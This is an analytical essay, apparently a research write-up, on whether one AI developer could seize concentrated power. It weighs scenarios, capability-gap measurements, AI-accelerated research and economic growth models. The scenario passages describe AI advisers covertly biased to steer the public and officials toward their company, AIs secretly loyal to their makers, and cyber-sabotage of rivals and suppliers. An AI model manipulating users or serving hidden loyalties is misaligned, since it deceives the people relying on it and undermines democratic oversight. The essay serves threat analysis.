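By 2032 the council directs hundreds of millions of AI workers, and AI companies provide most federal tax revenue. The president proposes to block a merger that would give Apex and another developer, Paradox AI, a combined 60% of the computing power behind American AI. The council's economic models predict collapse and a Chinese victory if the merger doesn't go ahead. When members of the public ask their personal AI advisers, most of which run on Apex or Paradox models, the advisers argue persuasively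 that the merger serves the national interest, and the president's proposal fails.

In this scenario, the US economy has tripled by 2035 while other countries have stagnated. If the tripling began in 2029, the economy grew by about 20% a year. The executives could now seize the council outright but don't need to, because their AIs draft most of its proposals and evaluate the options. News, government briefings and personal advice all pass through systems the executives control, so hardly anyone can get an unbiased picture of events.

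Hadshar thinks the main danger comes from power grabs, economic forces and interference with public understanding acting together. Money buys political influence, for instance, and confused voters are less likely to object.

A power grab might not take many people. 80,000 Hours cites coups in which 150 soldiers overthrew the president of Gabon, 60 deposed the president of Dahomey (now Benin) and 10 carried out Ghana's 1981 coup. Small forces can win if the rest of the army believes they have already won, so control of information matters even in a military coup. However, these examples come from countries with weak institutions, and the profile notes that mature democracies almost never have coups. Hadshar worries that automated forces would remove the need to persuade soldiers. The AIs running these forces might be openly loyal to a head of state, secretly loyal to a company, or vulnerable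 to hackers.

Hadshar considers the possibility that one company outgrows the rest of the economy, but she also describes a more gradual economic force. Governments now depend on taxes from people who work. If AI companies supplied the revenue instead, governments would have less reason to look after their citizens, as already happens in some countries that depend on oil revenue. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, she estimated that oil provides roughly 30% of government revenue in Norway, 70% in the Gulf states and 90% in Equatorial Guinea. Norway may have stayed democratic because its institutions were strong before the oil money arrived, or because it never depended on oil as heavily as the others. Three rough estimates aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. The first would be reassuring for today's democracies, but the second would not, because in Apex's world AI companies already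 supply a larger share of government revenue by 2032 than oil does in Norway.

Interference with public understanding can be deliberate, or it can happen unintentionally when events move too fast for people to follow. Hadshar imagines a company lobbying every member of Congress individually, with offers of money and expert AI help for their re-election campaigns. She also describes elections that go on as usual while political parties use biased AI systems to help choose their candidates. The candidates then compete over who will give voters the largest handouts, while a few people behind the scenes decide foreign policy and investment. A company in that position wouldn't need to change many voters' minds, because all the candidates would already suit it.

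### Why power might stay distributed

Hadshar doesn't think this outcome is inevitable. AI might never become very good at persuasion or at AI research, so that no developer could build a large lead. Progress might also come to depend less on enormous training runs and more on the computing a model uses while answering. More companies could then afford to compete at the frontier. If competition remained strong, ordinary customers would have access to very capable models, which could narrow the gap in ability between them and the powerful.

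She also sees some political advantages in AI. It could make government more transparent and help large numbers of people find out what they want and press for it together. Workers might gain bargaining power for a while, since manual labour is hard to automate and could rise in value before it falls. They could use those years to strengthen institutions.

Her interviewer, Zershaaneh Qureshi, raised a more basic objection, that almost nobody wants extreme concentration of power, and many of those who would lose from it are already rich and influential. Hadshar agreed that they would fight "tooth and nail" if they could clearly see it coming. But she expects wars, unemployment and arguments about AI rights to compete for their attention. It may also be hard to distinguish ordinary lobbying from the beginning of a permanent loss of power. Some potential objectors might accept payment instead,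 because anyone who owns capital could become very rich.

People do often neglect a distant danger, and Hadshar points out that elites are already divided over AI safety. But distraction works less well on people whose own businesses are at stake. The other chief executives in Kastner's story pay close attention from the beginning, and he has to get the government to overrule them.

### Would users notice?

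Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, warned of the same danger in January 2026 when he said that AI companies could "brainwash" their users. A company whose chatbot a large part of the population already uses every day could try to influence those people without buying a news channel.

Before his warning, OpenAI's founders had discussed whether their own company could produce a dictator, as emails that came out in the lawsuit between Elon Musk and Sam Altman show. The AI Futures Project quotes Ilya Sutskever arguing against "a structure where you could become a dictator if you chose to".

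Qureshi had raised an obvious objection with Hadshar in December 2025, a few weeks before Amodei's warning. Someone who asks ChatGPT about OpenAI probably doesn't expect an impartial answer, so why would people believe AI systems about the companies that make them? Hadshar answered on the 80,000 Hours podcast that people could have said the same about the internet, but they learned which parts to trust. She expects people to rely on AI because they won't be able to keep up with events otherwise. She is less concerned about the general public than about smaller groups that check power, such as journalists and the Supreme Court.

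Hadshar conceded that people might stop using the systems if the bias became bad enough, which limits what a company can do. As long as several developers sell models of similar quality, users could also compare the answers. A small bias would be harder to spot but would also have less effect. Competition offers less protection when the companies want the same thing, as in the Apex story, where both companies' models recommend the merger. Real developers might also share an interest in how governments regulate or tax AI.

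Anthropic wrote its constitution for its general-access models. The AI Futures Project would go further and require every sufficiently powerful AI to follow the rules published for it, including AIs that a company uses only internally. It thinks an "appropriately concerned" government could prevent a secret loyalty more easily than it could prevent AIs from developing bad goals of their own. It recommends starting early with transparency about what happens inside the companies. Hadshar supports similar measures but warns that government oversight of AI companies could also make it easier for officials to abuse the technology themselves.

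### What each scenario requires

| | Omega Team | Kastner's chief executive | Apex AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who knows the plan | The whole team | One person | No plan at first; later, executives at two companies |
| Lead over rivals | No rival ever appears | Three to six months, until the merger | Months at first, then control of the council's systems |
| Money | Has to earn a fortune in secret | Already runs a leading company | AI companies come to provide most federal tax revenue |
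| Audience | Builds its own studios and news channels | Uses existing social media and AI assistants | Uses existing AI advisers and news services |
| Persuasion | Changes voters' beliefs over several years | Slightly biases feeds and advises officials | Biases many small decisions, mostly inside government |
| Role of government | Mostly fails to notice | Merges the rivals into one project | Creates the council and relies on Apex to equip it |
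| Control of the AI | Keeps it off the internet | Trusts it with almost everything | Relies on a bias that others can't detect |

In the newer scenarios, a leading AI company doesn't have to build a fortune from nothing or win an audience away from Disney, which were two of the Omega Team's hardest tasks. It still has to turn influence into political power, but it can concentrate on a few officials and advisers rather than whole electorates.

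But they depend much more on how the government acts. Tegmark's team succeeds partly because the authorities don't find out what it is doing. In the other two stories, the authorities know that AI is important and intervene in ways that give the company more power. Each time, their fear of China has to outweigh their suspicion of the company. Either plan would fail if the government split the work between several developers or insisted on auditors with equally good AI.

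Having fewer conspirators doesn't clearly make success more likely. Kastner notes that a group has more ways to influence events than one person, and that bringing likely whistleblowers into the plot leaves fewer people to expose it. He also thinks powerful AIs might make human allies mostly unnecessary. But a chief executive who replaces his accomplices with AIs has to trust the AIs completely. The Omega Team never trusts Prometheus that far, and accepts slower growth to keep it confined.

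The scenarios also differ in how much they depend on a lead in AI. The Omega Team and Kastner's chief executive both need a much better AI than anyone else has, at least until they have dealt with their rivals. Hadshar thinks power could become intolerably concentrated even if several companies remained about equally advanced, because their executives might hold it as a group. Evidence that rivals catch up quickly would therefore count heavily against the first two scenarios but much less against hers.

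## Could one developer get far enough ahead? The theory and the measured gaps

The Omega Team turns a head start into superintelligence in a weekend, and Kastner's chief executive needs to be just three to six months ahead when AI starts to do the research. Robin Hanson thought the Omega Team scenario very unlikely when he reviewed Tegmark's book in 2017, and much of his argument also applies to Kastner's.

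### Why Hanson expected modest leads

Hanson argues in *Tegmark's Book of Foom* that the story depends on a very particular discovery. One small team must find a fairly simple program design, still unknown today, that makes a computer better at thinking in general before it is good at any particular task. The computer must then be able to learn any task from little data and on modest hardware. The team must also keep the design secret while no other team is close to finding it.

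Hanson points out that students mostly learn specific skills and are famously bad at using them elsewhere, even when an exam question differs only slightly from one they saw a month before. Prometheus would have to generalise far better than its makers do. The closest precedent Hanson can think of is when early humans began to talk, reason and copy each other. That put one species in charge of the planet, but it took about a million years.

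Hanson finds little in the book to make the discovery seem likely. Tegmark suspects that a human-level mind could be simpler than the brain, since evolution had to produce something that could also assemble, repair and reproduce itself. Hanson doesn't see why anyone should put much weight on a suspicion. He accepts Tegmark's point that a team that grew fast enough would stay ahead, but that doesn't establish how likely a team is to find a way of growing that fast. Technology has mostly advanced gradually, and teams have usually had "only modest leads" over one another.

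The Swedish technology writer Mathias Sundin adds that AI in particular has developed openly and competitively, so a team that found something important would probably have rivals who had read the same papers and were trying similar things.

Another objection is that research needs experiments, data and equipment as well as thinking. A new fighter aircraft can take fifteen years to get from the first design to full production, and cleverer engineers could save only part of that time. Several people often make the same discovery at about the same time, once the ideas it builds on are available, so a shortage of clever people can't have been the only thing delaying it. DeepMind's AlphaZero mastered the board game Go in about a day by playing against itself, but it could work out who had won each game from the rules, without the experiments or observations a scientist needs to test an idea.

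Defenders of the fast scenarios answer that a better thinker needs fewer experiments because it knows which ones are worth doing. Their case is also easier to make for AI research than for aircraft, since most AI experiments are computer programs, which need a lot of computing but no wind tunnel.

### How three months can become a large gap

If AI systems can do AI research, a slight lead when the research starts to speed up might be enough for a developer to get far ahead, even without a secret method.

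Suppose two developers follow the same path, one three months behind the other, and their ability, measured on some scale, takes six months to double at first. If growth is steady, every later doubling also takes six months. If growth accelerates so that each doubling takes a quarter less time than the one before, the second takes 4.5 months and the third about 3.4.

| Months after the leader starts | Leader's advantage, steady growth | Leader's advantage, accelerating growth |
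|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.4 times | 1.4 times |
| 12 | 1.4 times | 1.7 times |
| 18 | 1.4 times | 2.6 times |
| 21 | 1.4 times | 5.3 times |
| 22 | 1.4 times | 9.1 times |

The columns barely differ for the first year. An observer who measured the gap at month 12 could reasonably conclude that the leader had only a modest advantage, but by month 22 that conclusion would be badly wrong.

The accelerating case can't go on for long, because the doubling times add up to 24 months, at which point ability would be infinite. Something, probably a shortage of computing power, has to slow the leader down before then. The follower reaches the same point three months later. The leader therefore has a large advantage for a short time, and needs to do something lasting with it before the follower catches up.

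The example also assumes that the follower learns nothing from the leader. The gap shrinks if the follower can copy the leader's methods or steal its model, and grows if the leader earns enough from its better AI to buy up the available chips.

### How far apart the developers are

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). In its data for spring 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scores 159, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 157, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 156 and Meta's Muse Spark 155. The uncertainty in each score is larger than the four-point gap between the highest and lowest.

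The release dates show how far apart these scores are in time. Anthropic released Opus 4.7 in mid-April, about two months after Google had passed its score. Meta also took about two months to match a level that OpenAI and Anthropic had both reached in early February. Google's lead lasted two weeks, from the release of Gemini 3.1 Pro on 19 February until GPT-5.4 Pro overtook it on 5 March. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, so these scores are out of date, but nothing in them suggests that any developer had a lead that others couldn't close.

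Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are further behind. Their lag matters because everyone else could still use these models if the leading companies stopped selling their best AI. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists several measurements of the lag. The British government's AI institute made another, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

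| Date | Source | What the tests covered | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General ability | About 3 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General ability | 4 months |
| August 2026 | Semafor | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| September 2026 | Epoch AI | Assembling IKEA furniture, from photos | About 7 months |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |

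Only the first two rows are directly comparable, and the later ones cover narrower skills, so the table doesn't establish that the gap has doubled in a year. The measured gap also depends heavily on the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on those with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private ones. Developers can train on public questions, even by accident, so I trust the private tests more.

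A lag of a few months can also mean a large difference in ability. The usual way to measure the lag is to find the earliest closed model that did as well as a new open model. Using this method, yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, found that the open model GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind, having matched GPT-5.4 with a score of 51. By then, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 60. In a more extreme case, the best score on the furniture test rose from 28% to 80% in ten months. At that average pace, a model seven months behind would score about 36 percentage points below the best.

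All of these measurements cover models available outside the companies, and the companies have better ones. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who thinks recent progress looks faster than before only if you count the unreleased models. Mowshowitz says one could argue from the public models alone that Anthropic's Mythos model was a single jump and that the pace was otherwise unchanged.

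This makes a lead hard to measure, because a company's products show only the minimum it can do. Anthropic might be six months ahead of OpenAI internally, or behind it, and comparing their products wouldn't show which.

### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

The best evidence comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, reviewing internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, at least on well-defined tasks.

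The estimate rests mainly on Anthropic's own version of the ECI, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other reasonable analyses give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the explanation. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

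If the figure of 1.9 is right, Anthropic now makes as much progress in three months as it used to make in nearly six. Whether this puts it further ahead depends on how fast other developers are improving. METR's estimate is only 1.4 when it includes other developers' models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises two possible reasons METR gives for the difference. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less closely tuned to the benchmarks than other companies' models. Either reason could explain the difference even if Anthropic isn't pulling ahead.

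Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to METR, the company said it wanted to withhold confidential material that might help its competitors move faster. This counts against Sundin's argument, because although AI development is still competitive, a leading developer now treats even the details of how fast it is moving as useful to its rivals.

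Doubling the overall pace takes much more than doubling the speed of the researchers. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works through the steps:

1. Models improve because companies use more computing to train them and because researchers find better methods. Suppose each used to supply half of the progress. If computing keeps growing at its old rate and total progress doubles, methods have to improve three times as fast (0.5 + 1.5 = 2). Cotra allows for two to three times.
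2. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing for experiments. In a simple economic model where the two matter equally (a Cobb–Douglas function), the pace of discovery is proportional to √(labour × experiment computing). If computing for experiments grows no faster than before, the labour has to become four to nine times as productive.
3. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. To allow for this, Cotra raises her estimate to about ten times.

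Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times, which is surprisingly close. Such self-reports can easily be too high, and Cotra calls her own figure very uncertain.

The second step also shows how strong the objection about experiments is, because in this model a hundredfold increase in research labour makes discovery only ten times as fast. A shortage of computing power greatly slows an intelligence explosion but doesn't prevent one if AI labour grows quickly enough. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted its analysis of the bottlenecks too.

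Anthropic has told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatically accelerated progress, roughly a doubling of the pace due to AI. Cotra thinks it already has. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed an early warning threshold for automated research.

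### Can AI choose the right experiments?

If computing is the scarce input, an AI that wastes less of it is as useful as a bigger data centre. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well AIs use a fixed amount of computing. It set eight research tasks, such as choosing training data or making a model resist hostile prompts, and allowed 40 hours on one high-end AI chip for each attempt. The AI under test chose which experiments to run and interpreted the results, while a second AI, the same in every attempt, wrote the code. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, and the best human attempt at each task served as the standard.

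The measure is how much computing it takes to reach a given result. If the expert needs 40 hours and the AI needs 20, the AI scores 2. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), and its attempts cost about $280 each, compared with about $9,100 for the experts. This efficiency doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every three months since.

I think this is the most direct evidence against the view that experiments will hold AI research back, though weaker than the headline figure suggests. The AI systems have become much faster at getting to a good answer, but the quality of their final results, ignoring how much computing they took, doubled only every 14.6 months and showed no acceleration. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the models were also worse than the experts at telling a real improvement from chance, and Claude Fable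 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check.

None of the 540 submissions that the researchers classified contained an invented component, meaning one with no precedent in the literature. Most combined or adjusted known techniques. The experts' submissions contained no invented components either, so the tasks may not have required invention.

Clear scoring helped the models a lot. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, the efficiency of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, the drop isn't statistically significant, and the experts it was compared with could see their scores. Even so, real research usually resembles the version with hidden scoring.

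TasteVal leaves out the choice of problem, which may be the hardest part of research to automate. METR tested something closer to it in its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Models had to design new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A developer could probably still make a lot of progress by leaving the choice of problem to its human researchers and automating everything else.

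### The forecasts

METR's assessment had a large effect on the AI Futures Project. Five days after it came out, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) announced in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down substantially. By this they mean roughly an AI so good that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than the AI, even if those researchers were the best in the world. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

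These forecasts have changed over time. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that progress was running at about 65% of the pace in the pair's *AI 2027* scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines. Kokotajlo, who expected the superhuman researcher soonest, still gave it only an even chance of arriving before 2029. Then METR's figures implied that AI was already making progress 1.7 times as fast, which put the real world five months ahead of the scenario. Even the most aggressive version of the group's model had given that less than a 4% chance of happening by November.

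A model whose forecast misses by this much within three months has something wrong with it, and the forecasters couldn't say with any confidence what. They checked the model against several simpler methods. Extending recent trends gives dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. Keeping the old model but using only the runs that match METR's estimate gives February 2027.

The agreement is less reassuring than it looks because several of the methods start from METR's assessment or Anthropic's own reports. If METR has overestimated the acceleration, their dates will all be too early. TasteVal provides a partly separate check. Jaffe and Sherburn put their results into the group's earlier model, which moved the median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes research at a large company speeds up at the same rate as small experiments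 on a single chip.

Whether one developer can get far ahead depends less on when a superhuman AI researcher arrives than on what happens to the gap then. Lifland and colleagues think that if American companies train one soon, China will probably be able to steal the recipe and perhaps the model's weights. A successful theft could quickly erase most of the lead, however fast the leader had been advancing, though the thief would still need enough computing power to use what it had stolen.

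### What has held up since 2017

Hanson was right that no simple trick would work on modest hardware. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations, and its more speculative figure for xAI's Grok 4 is over 20 times higher. Most of the recent gains in programming and mathematics have come from training on problems whose answers a computer can check, and progress has been slower on problems it can't check. This is much closer to Hanson's picture of learning particular skills than to an AI that first becomes intelligent and then learns whatever it needs.

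He also seems to have been right about rivals. The leading developers' public models are about two months apart, and methods spread quickly enough that followers don't need to match the leader's spending. DeepSeek's V3.2 used about a fifth of GPT-4's training compute and scored 146 on Epoch AI's index, 20 points more than GPT-4 scored in 2023.

His doubts about generalisation have held up less well. One model can now write software, prove theorems and design experiments, though it took enormous amounts of data to get there. His appeal to history is also weaker. Teams in most industries have had modest leads, but a better aircraft didn't design the next one, whereas AI now does a large share of the work of improving AI. We can't infer from those past leads what will happen once that work accelerates.

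None of this makes the Omega Team's plan workable, because the team needs about two years just to make its news channels the most trusted. A rival three months behind would match everything the team's AI could do long before the first election, and could expose the plan or copy it. Kastner's chief executive handles this problem better by using his short lead to persuade the government to take away his rivals' computing.

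## Could one company outgrow the rest of the economy? The growth models

A developer that is a few months ahead has to turn its lead into a lasting advantage. One way would be to grow until it produced more than the rest of the world combined, since nobody could then outspend it. The Omega Team's media business brings in $36.5 billion a year, less than 0.04% of a world output of roughly $100 trillion. It would have to double about ten more times to approach half.

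Anthropic and OpenAI now both take in more than the fictional company. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion from July to September. OpenAI took in $10 billion over the same period, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026).

| | Revenue per day | Revenue per year at that pace | Share of world output | Doublings needed to reach half |
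|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omega Team, third month | $100 million | $36.5 billion | 0.04% | 10.4 |
| OpenAI, third quarter of 2026 | $109 million | $40 billion | 0.04% | 10.3 |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | $185 million | $67 billion | 0.07% | 9.5 |

The two companies have counted revenue differently in the past, so the gap between them is approximate. These shares are also too high for businesses that spend heavily on other companies' computers, because world output counts only the value each company adds to what it buys. Anthropic's latest figure is about $81 billion a year, which the company calculates by scaling up roughly one month of charges, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). That is still under 0.1% of world output.

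A year earlier, Anthropic took in only about $15 million a day. Its income has since grown twelvefold. The Omega Team's income grows faster, tenfold in two months, but Anthropic grew in public and against strong competitors, so a developer can evidently earn this much without secret film studios.

Turning revenue into profit is harder. The Omega Team makes films for almost nothing, while Anthropic spent $17.5 billion in the quarter and made an operating loss of $567 million. Nolan notes that Anthropic made a profit if one excludes share-based pay and a charge for matching employees' donations. On that basis its margin was 15%, or about $2.6 billion. The Omega Team has a smaller business, but if it kept only half of its revenue, it would have $4.6 billion a quarter to spend on news channels. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) cites the Wall Street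 Journal's view that OpenAI "remains far off from profitability".

Revenue growth is also slowing. Anthropic's revenue rose 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third, so its doubling time went from about ten weeks to more than five months. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months before and nearly 20% below its own projections for the quarter, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). If Anthropic kept growing by 47% a quarter, its annual revenue would pass half of today's world output in a little over four years. It would run out of customers with money to spend long before then, unless the economy started to grow much faster.

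### How a larger economy could pull away

In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson, who co-wrote the group's report on AI-enabled coups, explains how that might happen. He writes mainly about countries and considers only the economics, not whether other countries would use force to stop the leader. He calls his conclusions tentative.

In recent history, countries have doubled their output about every 30 years. If two economies grow at the same steady rate, one that is eight times as large as the other today will still be eight times as large in a century.

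Davidson expects this to change with artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI that can automate physical as well as mental work. A country can already spend its output on more machines, but it can't manufacture more workers. With AGI it could, and the extra workers would produce more output, which would pay for still more workers. Growth would then keep accelerating.

He illustrates this with the equation Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is an economy's starting size, t is time and k is a constant that sets how strongly size feeds growth. The equation implies that an economy's growth rate at any moment is k times its current size, so an economy three times as large grows three times as fast. With k = 0.01, time in years and starting sizes of 3 and 1, the gap widens like this:

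| Year | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Larger economy's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 1 | 75% |
| 10 | 4.3 | 1.1 | 79% |
| 20 | 7.5 | 1.25 | 86% |
| 30 | 30 | 1.4 | 95% |
| 33 | 300 | 1.5 | 99.5% |

Growth in this model would become infinite a few months after year 33, so something has to stop it before then, as with accelerating AI ability. The smaller economy follows the same curve 67 years behind and can eventually reach the same limit.

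For this reason, Davidson considers whether a leader could make its position permanent by claiming resources that nobody owns yet, especially in space. Most of the sun's energy is one such resource, since less than a billionth of it reaches the Earth. He leaves open whether a country with 60% of world output could claim much more than 60% of these unclaimed resources.

### Why most economists expect less

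Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much. A standard reason for doubt is that production needs many things at once, and whatever is still slow holds back the rest. If AI made 70% of the work in an economy free and instant, but the other 30% went no faster than before, output could rise to about 3.3 times its old level. After that, it could grow only as fast as people got better at the remaining 30%.

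Davidson's definition already covers this, because robots would do the remaining 30% too. The disagreement is then about whether anything important would stay scarce once machines could do all the work. Land, minerals, energy and the time that physical experiments take are obvious candidates. Nobody has observed an economy with AGI, so the main evidence is that growth in the richest countries was fairly steady through several past waves of automation. Those waves are a weak guide to full automation, because none of them automated everything.

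If the economists are right, the equation doesn't apply and a leading country has no automatic way to pull away. A company could still grow far faster than the world economy by taking business from others, as Anthropic has, but that growth would end once it had taken all the business it could.

### Trade, chips and copying

Even if growth accelerates, a country that trades with others doesn't grow alone. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If the countries producing the other three quarters traded among themselves, their larger combined economy would outgrow the United States. A leader therefore needs to start with more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. Forethought points out that Britain's share rose eightfold between 1500 and 1900, and that if the ratio of American output to everyone else's rose by as much, the American share would be about 72%.

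This comparison supports Davidson less than it seems to. Britain industrialised first, but its rise took four centuries and, by his figures, left it with 8% of the world economy, far below half. His argument about alliances is stronger. The United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia together already produce about half of world output, although his figures add up to only 50.5%, so the group would fall below half if any one of them left.

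No country can make everything it needs, either. The chip industry depends on specialised steps in many places, and without trade the United States would have to rediscover what the Dutch company ASML knows about making chip-printing machines. Davidson replies that a leader with more than half of world output could withstand the disruption. If ending trade cut everyone's output to a third, the leader would still have the larger economy and would recover within weeks or months if growth were fast enough. It might also win a favourable trade deal just by threatening to end trade, or it could withdraw gradually. All this assumes that the damage falls about equally on both sides, which it wouldn't if the leader lacked an essential machine.

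Davidson takes technological diffusion most seriously. Copying a technology is easier than inventing it, which helped Japan and China grow faster than the United States in the twentieth century. AI methods also spread easily. He thinks OpenAI made its o1 reasoning model much easier to reproduce just by announcing it with a graph of how its performance improved with more computing. Customers can train their own models on the answers of a model they pay to use, and anyone who buys a robot can take it apart.

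To stop this, a country would have to forbid its own companies from making profitable sales. American AI would be most valuable when combined with workers, factories and raw materials, and most of those are abroad. Davidson imagines an American AI telling workers in a German factory how to build better robots. The new robots would be in Germany, along with much of the knowledge of how to make them, and the next generation would probably start there too.

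Davidson also considers whether outgrowing others would set a dangerous precedent. If 100 people had equal shares of the economy, any 51 of them could trade only with each other and outgrow the other 49, but then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresaw this might prefer never to start. Davidson replies that some would take the risk anyway, and that AI might help them make promises they couldn't break. He finds it more convincing that a shared ideology could hold an alliance together, and that a single country's government could stop part of the country from breaking away.

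He concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest, but only with a well-coordinated effort to block diffusion. The United States and its allies might do this by expanding their existing limits on chip exports to authoritarian countries. A small group that had already seized a government might also do it, but would have little need to take power through economic growth.

### What a single company would have to do

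Davidson adds an appendix on whether one company could outgrow the world. He considers it unlikely but "surprisingly plausible".

The company would start by gaining a monopoly on the most advanced AI. It might be the first to automate AI research, and its methods would then improve rapidly for a while. To make this lead last, it could buy most of the world's AI chips. It might be able to afford them because its impressive demonstrations attracted more investment or because better methods let it earn more from each chip. It could also lobby for favourable regulation or sabotage its rivals with cyberattacks.

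The monopoly might survive for months or years while the company fought competition lawsuits, warned politicians that intervening would damage the economy and tried to make the government depend on its services. AI would eventually do so much more thinking than people that the company would control almost all the world's mental labour. 80,000 Hours suggests that such a monopoly could earn trillions of dollars a year. Each trillion is about 1% of world output, so the company's earnings would still be far below half of world output.

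To outgrow the rest of the economy, a company would also need more than half of the world's physical capital, such as factories and machines. Forethought puts the existing stock at about $400 trillion, or four years of world output. Even a company that spent $1 trillion a year would need 200 years to buy half of it.

So the company would have to build machines that could build more machines, and do it before a rival's AI caught up. Davidson generously gives it $1 trillion of physical capital and nine months. If the capital doubled every month, it would grow to $512 trillion, more than everyone else has. But he expects it to double only about once a year right after AGI arrives, and at that rate it would grow to just $1.7 trillion in nine months.

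He later revised this part. A company might go through an intelligence explosion in software alone before its rivals caught up, and he now thinks the calculation should start when that explosion ends. By then the company's AI would be much better at designing robots, so a one-month doubling time seems more plausible to him than it did before.

A starting sum of $1 trillion is no longer absurd. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic has committed to about $901 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing. But only $70.7 billion falls due in the year after September 2026, and the payments continue until 2045. Data centres also don't build more data centres, so this spending doesn't start the kind of growth Davidson describes.

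Davidson thinks diffusion would be less of a problem for a company than for a country, because a company is better coordinated and can turn down sales that would help its rivals. But the leading developers currently earn billions by selling access to their AI, and a developer that stopped would lose the income it needed to buy factories. Davidson also expects that the company would have to lobby hard against government intervention, since an industrial base of that size could produce weapons.

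### Kokotajlo's case for the company

Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, told Davidson that he was overestimating how readily technology would spread to competitors. Kokotajlo argued that people leak secrets, spy and take products apart at human speed. If the leader's technology is advancing 100 times as fast as normal, a competitor that takes a year to copy a machine ends up with one that is 100 years out of date at the normal rate of progress. He also expected leaks to stop once AIs had replaced the employees who knew the secrets.

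Davidson couldn't see why AI would speed up inventing more than copying, since the copier has the finished product as a clue. It turned out that he was assuming other countries would have powerful AI of their own or could buy it from the leader, while Kokotajlo was assuming they would have nothing comparable for months. On a rough reading of *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo thought a six-month lead could eventually make the leader's research about 100 times as fast as its rival's. Davidson accepted that copying might then be too slow.

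Kokotajlo's plan for the company looks a lot like the Omega Team's. The company would sell drugs, games, films and software, and spend the income on labour and raw materials to build a robot industry that it kept to itself. Once the robots were multiplying quickly enough, the company would no longer need customers. Kokotajlo gave a chance of between 5% and 50% that superintelligent AIs could get from a data centre to something like self-replicating nanobots in under three months. Davidson agreed that the chance was above 5%.

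They disagreed more about the companies whose help the leader would need. Davidson thought ASML could demand a large share of the profits, because it could wait six months and work with the runner-up. Kokotajlo suggested that the leader might hack ASML, buy it, bribe its staff or pay its suppliers to switch sides. Davidson replied that ASML keeps important data on machines with no internet connection, and that some of its knowledge isn't written down. He said that going to the suppliers would take many months, because ASML's factories contain years of the suppliers' output.

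ASML could no longer wait for the runner-up if the leader stopped anyone else from building superintelligence. Davidson called the possibility of such sabotage Kokotajlo's strongest argument. Kokotajlo thought a company could achieve much the same result by getting the government to merge it with its rivals, as the chief executive does in Kastner's scenario.

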